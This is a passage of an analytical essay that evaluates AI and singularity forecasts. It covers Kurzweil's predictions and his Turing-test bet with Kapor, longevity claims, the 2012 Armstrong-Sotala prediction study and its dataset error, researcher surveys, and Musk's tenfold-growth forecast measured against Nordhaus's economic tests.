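Kurzweil's defenders often say that he predicts the right events but dates them too early. He makes a version of this argument himself. His book gave forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so he thinks it unfair to hold him to a single year. He adds that his critics had said the things he described were centuries away or would never happen, not that he was off by a few years.

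This is a reasonable reply to those critics, but it is less helpful to the executives who pay to hear such forecasts. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, arriving before the supporting technology is ready or after the opportunity has passed. As Rennie pointed out, anyone who had planned a product around Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or translating telephones could have been in serious trouble.

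Calling Kurzweil's predictions "early" could mean that everything comes ten years late or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Both versions move the 2009 predictions, made in 1999, to 2019. For the 2019 predictions, a ten-year delay gives 2029 and a doubling gives 2039. One reader of Armstrong's results gave the ten-year delay a 15 per cent chance and the doubling 25 per cent. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern. He also noted that most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so the score should rise over time even if Kurzweil had no special insight into dates.

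By December 2026 the forecasts for 2019 are seven years overdue. The following selection is too small to give a new percentage, but it covers several different kinds of technology:

| Forecast for 2019 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People begin to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers | True. Millions of people use AI companions |
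| Virtual artists emerge in all the arts | Largely true. AI makes pictures, music, video and fiction |
| Simulated teachers do most of the teaching | Partly true. Good ones exist, but people still do most teaching |
| Most roads have automated driving systems | False. Some cities have driverless taxis, but people drive most cars |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes | False. Video calls are routine, but on flat screens |
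| A fully convincing virtual sense of touch is widely available | False |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | False. It is about 79 in the United States |

The first forecast was only that people were "beginning" to have such relationships, and it arguably came true on time, because Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice already had a huge following in China. Progress in AI has also made some of the criticism outdated. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a person, but anyone with a phone can now do so.

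Kurzweil's forecasts that needed only better software have mostly come true or are getting close, but those that needed new equipment on people's bodies, changes to the roads or a longer life have not. A commenter on Armstrong's first study noticed the same pattern in 2020, before the best evidence for it existed, writing that Kurzweil's errors were mainly about hardware and biology and that his software forecasts were much better. For example, Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in chips by 2019, and silicon still dominates, but he was right that neural networks would be in wide use.

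"Right but early" is therefore a fair description of his record on AI, but it doesn't yet fit most of his predictions about virtual reality. Headsets can now fill a wearer's field of view convincingly, but a full-body sense of touch is a different engineering problem that better language models do little to solve.

### The 2029 forecast and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is among those that have done well. In 2005 he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", as quoted by AI Impacts. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with hidden participants and tries to tell the machine from the people. According to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news article from September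 2026, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI in about 2029.

Researchers have run several versions of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. They told the newer models to adopt a human persona. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that the researchers used as a baseline, 21 per cent of the time.

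If judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick it as the human 50 per cent of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time, so it seemed more human than the humans did. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that something is wrong with an experiment when judges score below chance. It makes this argument about an earlier experiment, in which judges correctly identified GPT-4 only 46 per cent of the time. The objection is even stronger for GPT-4.5, which judges identified correctly only 27 per cent of the time. They must have noticed some difference between the machine and the humans and misread it. People who knew what to look for might have used the same difference to identify the machine.

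The results also depend heavily on the instructions and the judges. *Who are you?* (2026) stresses that the 73 per cent figure depended on the persona. It describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and those facing a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, so success is not limited to English, but only 36 people completed that experiment. These results are good evidence that AI can pass for a person in a short chat with an ordinary judge.

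Kurzweil's bet is much harder to win. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. The candidates may lie about their life histories. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

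Even a perfect imitation, for which each judge's ranking of the four candidates would be random, would meet the second condition, on ranking, in only 56 per cent of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but leave the detailed procedure to a committee, so the computer's chances depend heavily on whether it has to pass one trial or most of them. A machine that seems more human than people do, as GPT-4.5 did over a few minutes, would have a better chance than a perfect imitation.

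Forecasters on the website Metaculus think Kurzweil will probably win. On the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), 525 of them together gave him an 85 per cent chance. Kurzweil may call for a session before 2029 if he pays for it or raises the money.

Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims. He is less strict about the date. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil argues that Kapor would then deserve the money from their bet, but that his own vision would have been essentially correct. An error of four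 years would indeed be small for a forecast made in 1999.

Passing the Turing test may not prove much by then. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge AI centre, says that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) reports that some people think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some deny that they have passed. A convincing imitation also requires a machine to hide its strengths. Jones told reporters that the successful models could show the "fallibility" of humans, and a system that proved a difficult theorem during a two-hour chat would reveal that it was a machine.

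The current abilities of AI systems are better evidence for the 2029 forecast. As of late 2026, they have proved major theorems and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities are uneven, though, and they can still do worse than a competent employee at deciding which findings matter in a piece of research. Whether they reach "human level" by 2029 may depend on whether that means matching people at most intellectual work or at all of it. The forecast looks good under the first meaning and at least plausible under the second, and very few of Kurzweil's critics in 1999 would have called it even plausible.

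The success would not fully vindicate his method, since engineers did not copy the brain and chips fell far behind what his formula predicted. AI companies made up much of the difference by spending enormous sums on computing and finding better algorithms. So he may be right about the date partly because two errors cancelled out, in which case his method could fail badly on another subject.

### Adding a year every year

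Life extension is such a subject. Kurzweil and Diamandis have given several dates for it:

| Year of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Life expectancy will be over 100 by 2019 and 120 by 2029 |
| 2001 | Within ten years, science will add more than a year of life every year |
| 2016 | It will do so by about 2029 |
| 2026 | Escape velocity will follow human-level AI, perhaps before 2030 (Diamandis) |

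Between 2001 and 2016, the expected date moved from 2011 to 2029, so it went from 10 years away to 13. It has hardly moved since, so the current prediction will soon be tested.

When Kurzweil made the 2001 forecast, he said life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, as poorer countries caught up by preventing early deaths. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 77 in 2001 to about 79 in 2024, a gain of roughly a month per year. It was close to 79 in 2019 and fell to about 76 in 2021, during the pandemic, before recovering.

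Kurzweil has since explained that he means the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. This measure suits his purpose better, but it has also risen by about a month per year. An American aged 65 could expect about 18 more years in 2001 and just under 20 in 2024. Escape velocity would require about twelve times that rate.

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil put life expectancy at 23 a thousand years earlier, 37 two hundred years earlier and nearly 80 at the time of writing. The early averages were low mostly because so many children died. A vaccine that saves a baby can add seventy years of life, while a treatment that saves an 85-year-old from a heart attack may add three or four before something else kills them. Medicine has already prevented most early deaths in rich countries, so further large gains would have to come from slowing ageing, and no treatment has yet slowed it much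 in people.

Kurzweil's answer, which he also gave Horgan at the 2008 Summit, is that medicine is becoming an information technology. Yet American death rates have not fallen in step with the cost of DNA sequencing, because knowing a person's genes is only the first step towards treating that person. He was similarly optimistic in his 1999 book, where a fictional woman from the future tells him that new drugs, particularly ones that cut off a tumour's blood supply, have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that, which Rennie described as having it both ways. Doctors do use such drugs now, but cancer is still one of the main causes of death.

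Diamandis has a better argument in 2026 than Kurzweil had in 2001. If human-level AI comes first, it could do medical research much faster, and progress would no longer have to follow the old trend. AI's recent successes in mathematics make this more plausible. But a mathematician can check a proof by computer within hours, while a doctor has to wait for patients to age to find out whether a drug delays death. Even if an AI designed an excellent treatment in 2027, the treatment could hardly change national death rates by 2030. Escape velocity also depends on treatments that nobody has invented yet, so a claim to have reached it would be very difficult to check at the time.

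Diamandis earns money from the subject, too. He co-founded Human Longevity, which sells genome sequencing and body scans, and Fountain Life, whose clinics sell yearly memberships for preventive health checks. Kurzweil has written two health books with the physician Terry Grossman, one subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. An early date makes the products more attractive, because a customer who expects escape velocity in about four years has a strong reason to pay for anything that might help them survive until then. These interests don't make the forecast wrong, and both men may sincerely believe it.

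## The Singularity Institute's study of AI predictions

Kurzweil turned 78 in 2026, so human-level AI in 2029 and longevity escape velocity soon afterwards would arrive just in time to prolong his life. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern, in which people who forecast AI expect it towards the end of their own lives, the Maes-Garreau law. Another piece of folk wisdom is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A forecast in that range makes the forecaster's work sound important, but nobody can prove it wrong in mid-career.

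The Singularity Institute tested both ideas in 2012, the year it sold the Summit. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on its behalf and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who also organised the volunteer checks on Kurzweil, analysed them with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). They put the whole dataset online, and another researcher later used it to find a mistake in their best-known result.

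### Turning statements into dates

Nobody had asked these forecasters a standard question, so Armstrong read extracts and reduced each prediction to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's year when the prediction came from a panel. When a forecaster named the year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, he took that year. Some forecasters had dated only partial AI or superintelligent AI. He used those dates unchanged because the list contained roughly equal numbers of each.

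These rules can give very different dates to predictions that mean nearly the same thing. "In about 100 years" is coded as 100 years, but "within about 100 years" is treated as a range and coded as 50. The research group AI Impacts recoded the statements for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, using the date when each speaker implied that AI would be more likely than not. It also removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, which left 65 entries. The median was 2030 under Armstrong's rules, both before and after these removals, and 2037 under the new rules. This seven-year difference is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters, whose dates were often fifty years apart.

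Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster had left to live for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later tested the same idea, known as the Maes-Garreau law, with its own version of the data. If the law held, older forecasters would expect AI much sooner because they have less time left, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was practically zero (−0.017). The law fails as a general rule, although one famous forecaster may fit it perfectly. Many forecasters may still expect to live to see AI without fitting the law, such as a 30-year-old who predicts it in twenty years.

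The theory that AI is "always 20 years away" did better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. But the theory also requires the gap to stay the same. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the gap would have shrunk by a year every year. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found no such shrinkage, and predictions from before and after 2000 looked much alike. Most of them were made within about twenty years of each other, though, which is too short a period to establish "always". All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than the median of 30 years away. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent, so the early forecasters may have been more optimistic, although a larger early survey does not show this.

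### The missing column

The 2012 paper also compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and found almost identical patterns. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a strong hint that experts were guessing like everybody else. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, found that the dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the comparison to a column headed "expert authority", which marked exactly 62 predictions as resting on an expert's unexplained judgement rather than on a model or an argument.

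So an AI researcher who gave reasons could be classed as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. It is not very surprising that the two groups made similar predictions, since they share some members, though these overlaps account for only a little over a tenth of the data.

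Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, confirmed that he had coded the data one way and that the codes were then misunderstood. He was embarrassed by the error but proud that sharing the data had let someone catch it. He also warned against discarding the whole paper, and he was right. The error invalidates the comparison of experts with non-experts, the inference that both groups reason alike, and every figure for "experts" alone. It does not affect the tests of the two folk theories or the finding that forecasters disagree by decades, because these do not depend on knowing who was an expert. The argument from psychology that the task is a bad one for experts also stands, because it does not use the dataset.

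Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions looked much like the current ones. This observation deserved little weight because, by 2012, only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed, which excludes most long-range forecasts.

The Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter now carries a note that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error", which is too sweeping. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news article about a 2023 survey, still cites the 2012 research for the withdrawn result that experts predict AI no better than the public.

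When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by what they actually did, the groups looked different. The medians below cover predictions made since 2000, and the percentages are from Armstrong's own replacement analysis, which Grace published:

| Group | Median year for AI | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
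| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The last group has fewer than ten predictions, so one or two more could change its figures a lot. Still, the corrected data suggest that people closer to the subject expected AI earlier. They may have known more, or people who already expected AI soon may have been more likely to enter the field.

### Who turns up to be asked

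In 2009, the year of the New York Summit, Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a research conference on artificial general intelligence. The respondents included six doctoral students, four faculty members and a patent attorney, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

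Some respondents asked which Turing test the question meant. The surveyors told them to assume an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, since a chatbot might pass the short version by trickery. Models have now passed short versions, so the 2040 estimate looks too late for those, but an hour with a determined judge is a harder test. The respondents did worse at predicting how AI would come about. A strong majority expected the crucial contribution to come from designs that combined several techniques, and they thought an extra $100 billion would bring the dates forward by only a few years, though a typing error meant that some of them saw the figure as $1 billion. Since then, the main advances have come from very large neural networks, on which companies have spent far more than $100 billion.

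People at such a conference are not a random sample. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that someone who thinks AI is nearly possible is more likely to make a career of it, and that someone who thinks general intelligence is nearly possible is more likely to attend AGI-09. Even if everyone then learns the same facts, the average forecast at the conference will be too early. AI Impacts estimated that this bias could make AGI researchers' forecasts up to two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, and AI researchers' forecasts up to several decades earlier than those of outsiders. It called these upper limits because expertise could explain some or all of the gaps.

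The same selection effect applies at Summits and executive courses, which people pay to attend, although most of the 2009 Summit's audience rejected Itamar Arel's forecast of AGI within ten years.

Public statements are also skewed toward early dates, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to mention it. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five have no reason to. Someone who collects predictions from these books will find a median in the 2020s, although the writers' real median is around 2050. The institute's database consists largely of public statements, and surveys of similar people tended to give dates roughly a decade later. The median was 2040 in the AGI-09 survey and 2033 among AGI researchers in the database.

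This was a good reason to distrust the enthusiasts in 2012, but AI systems now do much of the work of skilled programmers and mathematicians, which makes 2030 and 2033 look far better as forecasts than 2051 or 2101. The enthusiasts did not necessarily know more, since people who pick early dates at random will also look wise if AI comes early. But a reader who added twenty years to the AGI researchers' dates to correct for selection bias would now have a worse forecast than one who left them unchanged.

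### How fast the medians moved

The best way to avoid selection bias is to choose respondents before knowing their views. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they had shown interest in human-level AI. It asks them about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

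| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Distance at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

The first two dates come from *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). Grace and her co-workers later put the 2022 figure at 2060, which is why most accounts describe the next move as 13 years. That move took place in a single year, during which ChatGPT became famous. The predicted date came closer, slowly at first and then very quickly, whereas under the folk theory it should recede by a year every year. By 2023 the median, previously more than 25 years away, was within the 15-to-25-year window.

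Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also report a 10 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027. They checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part than others, which is not possible with a show of hands at a conference. The headline date for every task was 2047, but respondents who were instead asked about every occupation gave a combined answer of 2116. A machine that can do every task can surely do every job, so the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions, which would make the headline date later than 2047. The survey therefore does not show a single view held by the "median researcher".

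Wording also caused trouble for a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to answer repeated surveys. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose that description. The institute corrected the report after readers complained.

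As of early 2026, the most recent median from a large survey was still 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), while prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. AI Impacts had questioned another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Forecasters on Metaculus have moved their estimates further than the researchers have, though over a longer period. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records that their median for the first general AI went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

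### Forecasting with monthly feedback

Armstrong and Sotala expected bad forecasts before they looked at any data. Psychologists who study expertise find that people judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Chess players and weather forecasters are in this position. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2030 was forecasting a unique event and would have to wait forty years to find out. Forecasters could still have split the problem up or made interim predictions, as Armstrong and Sotala credited Kurzweil with doing, but a surprising number relied on little more than a feeling.

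Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can predict fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, but nobody knows when a missing idea will turn up. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers whose solution mathematicians seldom tried to date. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated AI would take 27 years to solve a problem of that rank. AI took three years, and the Riemann hypothesis itself was solved in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala were right that such dates are hard to guess, although most people who quoted them probably expected the guesses to be too early.

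AI forecasters now get more feedback. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises its dates about every quarter using METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. New measurements had persuaded him that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

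He had also lowered the target. Impressed by a new model, he decided that AI would need to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year ones. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and he had no measurement to show whether it was correct. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

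Forecasters can now break the problem into parts, some of which have monthly data, but they still rely on judgement to get from the parts to a final date. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* shows how much this matters. One team member's median for AGI went from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031, then 2033, then 2035 by November 2025. The move to 2033 came partly from corrections to the team's own model. In November 2026 the team changed its forecasts again after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. Three months before that, the earliest forecast among them gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

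Short-term forecasts are much easier to score. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for the coming year from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median prediction mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. The forecasters were mainly junior AI professionals who already expected human-level AI by 2040. AI Impacts had warned about forecasters like these, but they did well, at least over one year.

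Forecasts made over a slightly longer period offer evidence on whether experts predict AI better than other people, a question the 2012 paper failed to answer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. AI experts expected too little, but they came closer than the general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting world politics. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that these leaders have money to raise and a reason to exaggerate, but also see the next models before anyone else.

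Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would make any group that leans towards early dates look accurate, and it is little evidence of who can forecast twenty years ahead. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is a better test than most because the project chose a definite milestone and will know the result within about a year.

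## The Abundance Summit and the claim that the singularity has begun

In 2026 some prominent people stopped forecasting a date for the singularity and announced that it had arrived. After four AI models came out in one week in July, Diamandis wrote, "We're in the singularity." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast that month, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk on X, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

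Such statements are hard to check because anyone could make them in almost any month when AI was improving. In March, Musk had told Diamandis's Abundance Summit that the economy would be ten times larger in ten years, which is much easier to check.

### Tenfold in ten years

Singularity University lists Musk's session as "A Future of Abundance", alongside sessions on age reversal and delivery robots. In the recording, *Elon Musk* (Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, 2026), Diamandis began by joking that he was "still trying to monetize hope". He later asked Musk how many years ahead he could make reasonable predictions.

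Musk at first said that the path is hard to predict because AI progresses in overlapping S-curves, as Kurzweil thinks computing does. When Diamandis asked again, Musk warned that his answer would sound crazy, then said that the economy would be more than ten times its current size in ten years. He called a tenfold increase a "fairly comfortable prediction", provided that current trends continued and nothing like a third world war happened.

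To grow tenfold in ten years, the world economy would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year, doubling every three years. It has been growing by about 3 per cent a year. At that rate it would be a third larger after ten years and would take 78 years to grow tenfold. China grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978, one of the fastest long booms on record, but an economy growing at that rate is only 2.6 times as large after a decade. Musk must have meant that trends in AI and robotics would continue, because the trend in output would produce far less than tenfold growth.

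Growth would not have to jump to 26 per cent immediately, but every ordinary year makes the rest of the forecast more extreme:

| Years of 3 per cent growth first | Yearly growth needed after that | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3 years |
| 3 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| 7 | 101% | 1 year |

Musk may well expect the rapid growth to start late. Diamandis reminded him of an earlier prediction that growth would reach triple digits in about five years, which means the economy would at least double every year. Five ordinary years followed by five doublings would multiply the economy by 37, so the tenfold forecast was more cautious than the earlier prediction.

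Musk had told the financier Larry Fink at a World Economic Forum session that the growth would come from robots. He said economic output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots, and he expected robots to outnumber people. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase would add about $1,080 trillion. If each robot did $150,000 worth of work a year, perhaps by working day and night, that would take about 7 billion robots. Factories would have to build 700 million a year for ten years, about eight times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. Software could do much of the work without a body, which would reduce the number of robots needed. But Musk told the Summit that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus 3, would reach high-volume production only around the summer of 2027.

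He also predicted that the supply of goods and services would grow so much faster than the money supply that prices would fall, and that money would eventually become irrelevant. So far AI has pushed some prices up. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, found that the companies' demand for chips, electricity and specialised workers had been raising costs for two years and was now making consumer electronics more expensive. This does not refute Musk's prediction, since a building boom can raise prices before the buildings produce anything.

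Musk had a large financial stake in this optimism. When he gave the talk, he was preparing to sell shares in SpaceX, which had just merged with his AI company, xAI. Rogelberg (2026) reported in June, in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, that the sale had made him the first trillionaire. One of his shorter-term forecasts from the talk has already failed. He expected xAI to catch up with competitors on coding by about the middle of 2026, but in November he said that its Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK.

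When Diamandis asked whether democracy could keep up, Musk replied that people call it the singularity because it is hard to predict what happens inside it. He had also said that a "hard takeoff", a very sudden intelligence explosion, was already under way. If both statements are true, any ten-year forecast of economic output is doubtful.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what the statistics should look like if explosive growth were approaching. He defines an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year. Musk was predicting a singularity by that definition, since his forecast implied average growth above that rate over the coming decade.

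Nordhaus began by pointing out that cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow quickly. People also need food, and producers need labour, energy and materials. Rapid growth depends on how easily information can replace these, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond by using more than 1 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes a growing share of income. If the increase is less than 1 per cent, computing's share shrinks, and labour holds back growth however cheap computing becomes.

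With an elasticity above one, growth speeds up without limit. Information capital gradually does nearly everything, and the growth rate of output approaches

g = h + s · (Y/K)

Here h is the yearly improvement in the quality of capital, s is the share of output reinvested, Y is output and K is the amount of capital. Because each unit of capital keeps getting better, Y/K keeps rising, and growth rises with it. In Nordhaus's example, quality improves by 10 per cent a year, the elasticity is 1.25, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because output grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, pointed out that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, as long as machines can readily replace people.

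Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear: it was close to one |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receiving a rising share of income | Yes: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
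| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Rapid productivity gains outside information technology that official figures had missed | No |

He then extended the two rising trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. That share was about 40 per cent, and at the recent pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

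Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that were getting cheaper fastest. They were shifting slightly away from them, which reduced growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. This is a problem for Diamandis's six Ds. When digital photography makes an extra picture free, people spend the savings on other things, often ones that are not improving quickly. As a product becomes more completely "demonetised", its further improvement adds less to measured growth.

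*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the version Nordhaus published in 2021, raises some fair objections. One participant thought the tests relied on a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. Another remarked that a singularity even a hundred years away would be one of the most important facts about the future. Also, if an intelligence explosion starts only when machines can do research without people, national accounts from before then might show nothing unusual. The tests are better suited to detecting a gradual takeover of work by machines, which should leave traces along the way.

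### What the economy shows so far

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows Nordhaus's six signs and sets rules for judging the strength of the evidence from each. It warns that the signs are consistent with explosive growth but do not prove it is coming.

Optimists point mainly to productivity. American output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 per cent afterwards, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026). He theorises that companies spend years reorganising around a new technology, which lowers their measured productivity, before they see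 the gains. The same Fortune article quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noticed that output in information and communication industries was rising while employment fell.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* advises more caution. The Congressional Budget Office has already added an AI productivity gain to its forecasts, and the government will be short of money if the gain doesn't appear. Even if the optimists are right, doubling the 1.6 per cent rate would give 3.2 per cent, about an eighth of the rate Musk's forecast needs.

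One reason for the modest effect is that most work did not yet involve AI. Americans used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of their working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. For AI to raise total output by 26 per cent through those hours alone, each hour would have had to produce about five and a half times as much as before. The share has presumably risen since then, and AI agents can now work without a person alongside them, so the figure is a poor guide to 2027. It does show that the economy was far from the path Musk forecast shortly afterwards.

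Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. An economy growing by 26 per cent a year would grow that much every nine or ten days. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

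The five largest American technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The paper argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, and infers from their spending how large a productivity boom they must expect. The spending is better evidence than a remark on stage, because the companies will lose money if they are wrong. But it is only evidence of what they believe, and companies spent heavily on railways and fibre-optic cable before many of them failed.

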